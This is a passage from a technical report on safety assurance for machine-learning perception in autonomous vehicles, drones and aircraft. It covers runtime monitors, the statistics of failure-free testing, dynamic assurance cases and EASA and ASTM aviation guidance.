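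The PX4 monitor depends more on the drone's design. Its main signal exists because the drone has to turn to see. A drone with cameras on all sides could change its route repeatedly while facing the same way, and the monitor would register nothing unusual. Engineers would have to choose another signal, such as the commanded direction of travel, then retrain the monitor and set a new threshold. The 24 smooth but unsafe flights call for caution with any aircraft, since a planner can send steady commands that lead straight into an obstacle.

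## Judging whether the evidence supports deployment

A construction company that wants to use the rover has to decide whether it may drive near people when there is dust in the air. The company needs to know that the rover will not strike a person in dust. No amount of testing can prove this for every cloud and every person, so engineers first have to restate it as a claim that evidence could support. For example:

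*On this site, in dust through which the lidar can still measure at least 2 m, and at no more than 0.3 m/s, the rover strikes a person less than once in 10,000 hours of driving in dust.*

The company has to choose the acceptable strike rate. If each rover drives in dust for 100 hours a year, a single rover at this limit would strike someone about once a century, but a fleet of 100 would do so about once a year.

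### The evidence for one claim

| Part of the argument | Evidence needed | What one successful drive shows |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Records of how thick the site's dust gets and how often people are near the rover in it | The result for one cloud and one worker |
| Detector | Recall for people in real dust, at different distances and thicknesses | Whether it found that worker |
| Monitor | The share of the detector's failures that it catches, and its false alarm rate | One correct alarm |
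| Response | Braking tests with a full load on the site's worst ground, and tests with each service shut down | The rover slowed down once |
| Timing | The longest delay between dust reaching the camera and the brakes acting, with all the software running | One delay, if anyone measured it |
| Versions | A record of which detector, monitor and settings went through the tests together | One combination can work |

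Strong evidence in one row does not make up for a gap in another. A monitor that catches 99% of the detector's failures is no help if its alarms arrive after the rover has reached the worker.

A successful demonstration shows that the programs can work together, and a failed one would be a good reason not to deploy the rover. But one successful drive rules out only success rates below 5% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, ten successes out of ten rule out rates below 74%, and it takes 59 out of 59 to rule out rates below 95%. Langford's rover demonstrations are evidence for the response, but not for the timing or the monitor's miss rate.

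Together, the parts of the argument also have to support the safety claim. In MoDALAS, a degraded detector makes the rover slow down to 0.2 m/s. If the detector and the lidar have both missed a worker 2 m ahead, the rover will reach the worker in 10 seconds instead of about 7. It will still strike the worker, even though the monitor, the response and the timing all worked as designed. The engineers could make the rover stop instead, or add a bumper that stops it on contact and show that a touch at 0.2 m/s does not injure anyone. With the bumper, the claim would be about injuries instead of strikes.

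### Failures that the detector and monitor share

Suppose the detector fails in 2% of frames. How many of these failures go unnoticed depends on how often the monitor misses them:

| Detector failures that the monitor misses | Undetected failures, as a share of all frames | Average time between them at ten frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 50 s |
| 50% | 1% | 10 s |
| 100% | 2% | 5 s |

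An undetected failure in a single frame rarely causes a collision, because the detector may find the worker in the next frame. The danger comes from failures that last for many frames, which can happen when a cloud stays in front of the camera.

To find out which row applies, engineers have to test the monitor on frames where the detector failed. If the monitor misses 10% of all dusty frames, multiplying 2% by 10% is correct only if the monitor also misses 10% of the frames where the detector fails. It may miss many more of those, because both programs read the same image.

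For example, if the camera freezes on a clear picture of an empty path, the detector and the monitor both keep receiving that normal-looking picture. If both were trained on the same simulated dust, both may fail in real dust of an unfamiliar colour. Mistakes in the test data can also hide shared failures. If the person labelling a dusty picture cannot see the worker in it, neither the detector's miss nor the monitor's failure to raise an alarm will count as an error.

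A shared camera doesn't always make the monitor worse. Thick dust that hides a worker is itself easy to see. Langford's fog oracle for the KITTI images was most accurate in the most damaging fog. Whether a shared camera hurts a particular monitor therefore has to be measured.

An average can hide the shared failures even when engineers do count. Suppose they collect 200 detector failures:

| Conditions | Detector failures | Missed by the monitor | Miss rate |
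|---|---|---|---|
| Thick dust | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Thin haze with low sun | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| Total | 200 | 50 | 25% |

If engineers then collected another 800 failures in thick dust, with the same 4% miss rate, the overall miss rate would fall to about 8%, but the rover would be just as dangerous in low sun. Engineers should therefore report the miss rate separately for each condition. They should also count separate clouds as well as frames, since 200 failures from ten clouds are closer to ten independent tests than to 200.

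A monitor with its own sensor would share fewer failures with the detector. A dust sensor on the rover's mast would still work if the camera froze, but it would not help with low sun. A lidar can fail in the same dust as the camera, so engineers have to choose a second sensor that suits the failures they found. They can also cause some failures deliberately, for example by freezing the picture or covering part of the lens, and record whether anything raises an alarm.

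### How many hours without a failure

The company might prefer to skip this analysis and simply drive the rover until the record speaks for itself. This takes a very long time. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting through n hours without one is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate λ at which the chance of seeing no failures in n hours, e^(−λn), falls to 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996 / n, or about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours without a failure.

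A rover that drove in dust for 2,000 hours a year would need 15 years to accumulate 30,000 hours in dust. At 100 dusty hours a year, one rover would need 300 years and a fleet of 20 would need 15 years. Hours in clear air do not count towards a claim about dust. If a fleet drove for 30,000 hours in total and 5% of them were dusty, it would have 1,500 relevant hours, enough to show a rate below 1 in 500 hours.

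A safe rover can also fail this test by bad luck:

| True failure rate | Chance of 30,000 hours without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 5% |
| 1 in 30,000 hours | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 97% |

Even a rover whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit has about a one in four chance of failing at least once during the test. After one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.74/n, so the test needs 47,400 hours in total. Engineers should decide whether to allow this extension before the test begins. If they restart the count after every failure without fixing anything, a rover that fails too often will eventually pass by chance.

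Testing the rover over staged encounters instead of operating hours is much faster, because it can only strike someone who is in its path. Suppose site records show that a person enters the rover's path once in every ten dusty hours. A limit of one strike in 10,000 hours is then equivalent to one in 1,000 encounters, and showing that the rover meets it takes about 3,000 encounters without a strike. If each encounter is staged with mannequins and a dust machine and lasts two minutes, the testing takes 100 hours.

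The saving depends on new assumptions. The mannequins have to look and move enough like workers, the artificial dust has to resemble the site's, and the 3,000 runs have to be varied enough to count as separate trials. The estimated failure rate depends just as much on the site's records of how often people enter the rover's path. If people actually enter it once an hour, 3,000 runs without a failure support a claim of no better than one failure per 1,000 hours.

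The results of either test apply only to the versions tested. When engineers retrain the detector, the count of hours starts again unless they have a specific argument for keeping the old hours, for example that the change affects only how the rover detects deer. A company that updates its detector every month will therefore never reach 30,000 hours on a small fleet, and has to rely more on staged tests and on a backup that does not change with each update.

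### Assurance cases that change with new evidence

Engineers usually write an assurance case before deployment, when they know least about how the machine will behave on site. A dynamic assurance case is updated after deployment. New evidence can raise or lower confidence in a claim, and if the machine changes, a claim can be withdrawn until someone has tested it again.

Asaadi and colleagues estimated whether a taxiing aircraft was within 2 m of the runway centreline. They suggest updating the written argument between missions, at set points, because it exists mainly to convince people. During a mission, the machine needs a number it can act on, such as the probability that a claim still holds. Their reliability claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline, and their safety claim is that it does not run off the side of the runway. They left updating the assurance case with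 these numbers to future work.

A number like this does not always fall when it should. The model divides the aircraft's position into nine ranges, seven of them within the 2 m limit. When the observations are unlike the model's data, it spreads its probability evenly over the nine. This is a reasonable way to represent an unknown position, but it still puts 7/9, or 78%, inside the limit. With an exactly even spread, the chance of a violation is 22%, below the 30% at which the aircraft stops, so the aircraft would keep taxiing even though its position was unknown. A separate rule that stops the aircraft for unfamiliar observations would fix this.

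Combining old and new evidence can cause a similar problem. Suppose the rover's monitor caught 180 of 200 detector failures before deployment, or 90%. In its first month on a new site, people review the recordings and find another 30 failures, of which the monitor caught only 18, or 60%. The combined rate is 198 of 230, or 86%, so a claim that requires 85% still appears to hold. But if the monitor really caught 90% of failures on the new site, and the failures were independent, it would catch 18 or fewer out of 30 less than once in 10,000 such months. Engineers should check whether the new results agree with the old ones before combining them.

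The human review is essential because, without it, a month in which the monitor missed every failure would look like a month with no failures, and software that treated hours without alarms as evidence of safety would raise its estimate of the system's safety.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework that covers the machine's whole life. They have implemented only the first of its three stages:

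| Stage | What happens to the assurance case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Software rewrites parts of the argument when formal verification results change | Implemented |
| Operation | Monitors reopen a claim if an assumption fails or confidence drops below a threshold | Described |
| Change after deployment | Engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then plan new evidence | Described |

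They applied the design stage to an imagined robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts at a higher one. The tool RoboChart checks whether a model of the robot behaves correctly, and PRISM calculates the probabilities of different outcomes. When a PRISM requirement or result changes, the group's software regenerates the matching part of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, but engineers still have to link RoboChart results to the argument by hand.

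This solves a problem, since people easily forget to update an argument after a new analysis. But it provides no evidence about the robot's sensors, and a regenerated argument is only as good as the model behind it. If the PRISM model of the construction rover assumed that the monitor misses 10% of failures, the software would keep the argument consistent with that figure even if it were wrong.

The operation stage is the one that could correct the 10%. In the proposal, each claim can have a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, and an identifier that links it to monitor logs and mitigation actions. On the rover, reopening a claim about the monitor should at least trigger a ban on driving in dust until engineers have dealt with the claim. Updating the claim only in a file at the office would not change how the rover operates. For changes after deployment, the group suggests labelling each claim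 with the effort needed to renew its evidence. Engineers can then rerun the analyses that take little effort automatically and save their own time for the claims that matter most.

### What aviation guidance accepts from a monitor

Aviation guidance is the most developed attempt to decide how far a monitor can compensate for shortcomings in a learned component. It applies more directly to the drones than to a construction rover, which it does not govern.

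ASTM F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance that covers the Simplex arrangement, gives the monitor the largest role. Its 2021 edition requires developers to build the monitor and backup to the level of rigour set by the safety assessment. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, can then have weaker evidence of its own. Developers still have to define the safe limits and show that the monitor and backup cover them. As with any safety filter, this approach works well for a limit on altitude but does not protect a worker whom the sensors miss.

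The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects more of the learned component. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which reached Issue 02 in March 2024, is not binding, but companies can use it to prepare for approval until binding rules exist. The paper assigns two functions to monitors.

A monitor's first job is to detect inputs outside the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which engineers designed the component. EASA expects such monitoring and a safe response. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, likewise list supervising the environment during operation as mandatory under certification guidance. Simple limits, such as an altitude range or the hours from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., are easy to check. EASA acknowledges that limits for images are much harder to monitor and suggests out-of-distribution detection.

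A monitor can also compensate for some gaps in the evidence about the learned component. EASA accepts that developers may not be able to explain a network fully or meet every objective for how they trained and tested it. Developers can reduce the remaining risk by monitoring the network's output and switching to a conventional backup when it goes wrong. The monitor can compensate only for gaps in explainability and in learning assurance, which is EASA's term for evidence that the training data, training process and finished model are sound. It cannot make up for weak information security or an incomplete safety assessment. For example, a good dust monitor does not make up for leaving open trenches off the list of hazards.

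EASA also says that the monitor and backup may have to be independent of the learned component. A behaviour oracle that uses the same camera and simulated training images as the detector might not meet that requirement. It would also need its own learning assurance because it is a neural network.

For conventional software, aviation engineers normally rely on a disciplined development process rather than calculating a failure probability, and they treat only hardware as failing at random. For a learned component, EASA wants a disciplined process too and, where the safety assessment is quantitative, a cautious estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur. Sample size is again a problem for this estimate, and developers also have to allow for the difference between the component's error on the data they have and on new data.

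Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, describe a further demand, that developers show complete coverage of the design domain, with no critical gaps. This is hard to show for dust, because its thickness, colour and lighting all vary continuously. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's approach also depends on a defined domain but provides no further guidance on how to define one. A narrow domain is easier to cover, but the drone will leave it more often, so the monitor will have to detect more departures.

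EASA rules out some uses however good the monitor is. It will not at first accept learned components with items at the two highest development assurance levels, A and B, which aviation reserves for the most severe failures. Issue 02 also covers only systems in which a person can intervene in every decision. EASA gives an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one flight after an alert as an example of Level 3, "advanced automation". A remote pilot supervising 20 largely autonomous flights could therefore fall outside Issue 02.

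EASA (2026) proposed an Issue 03 that extends the guidance to Level 3, and invited comments until 12 August. EASA is also preparing formal rules in response to the EU's AI Act, and its proposal NPA 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would apply the framework to the separate areas of aviation regulation in 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described both Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07 as proposals. EASA advises authorities in that paper to ask how operators will detect degraded performance and changes in the data after deployment, and whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

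The industry standard for developing aeronautical systems with machine learning is not finished either. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it together as ARP6983 / ED-324. A draft was open for consultation in August and September 2025 (EUROCAE, 2025), when the joint committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still listed the standard as under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026. Until the final text appears, developers cannot rely on any credit it may give for a monitor, and should plan to provide full evidence for the learned component. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, so teams whose controllers learn by trial and error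 will probably have to wait longer.
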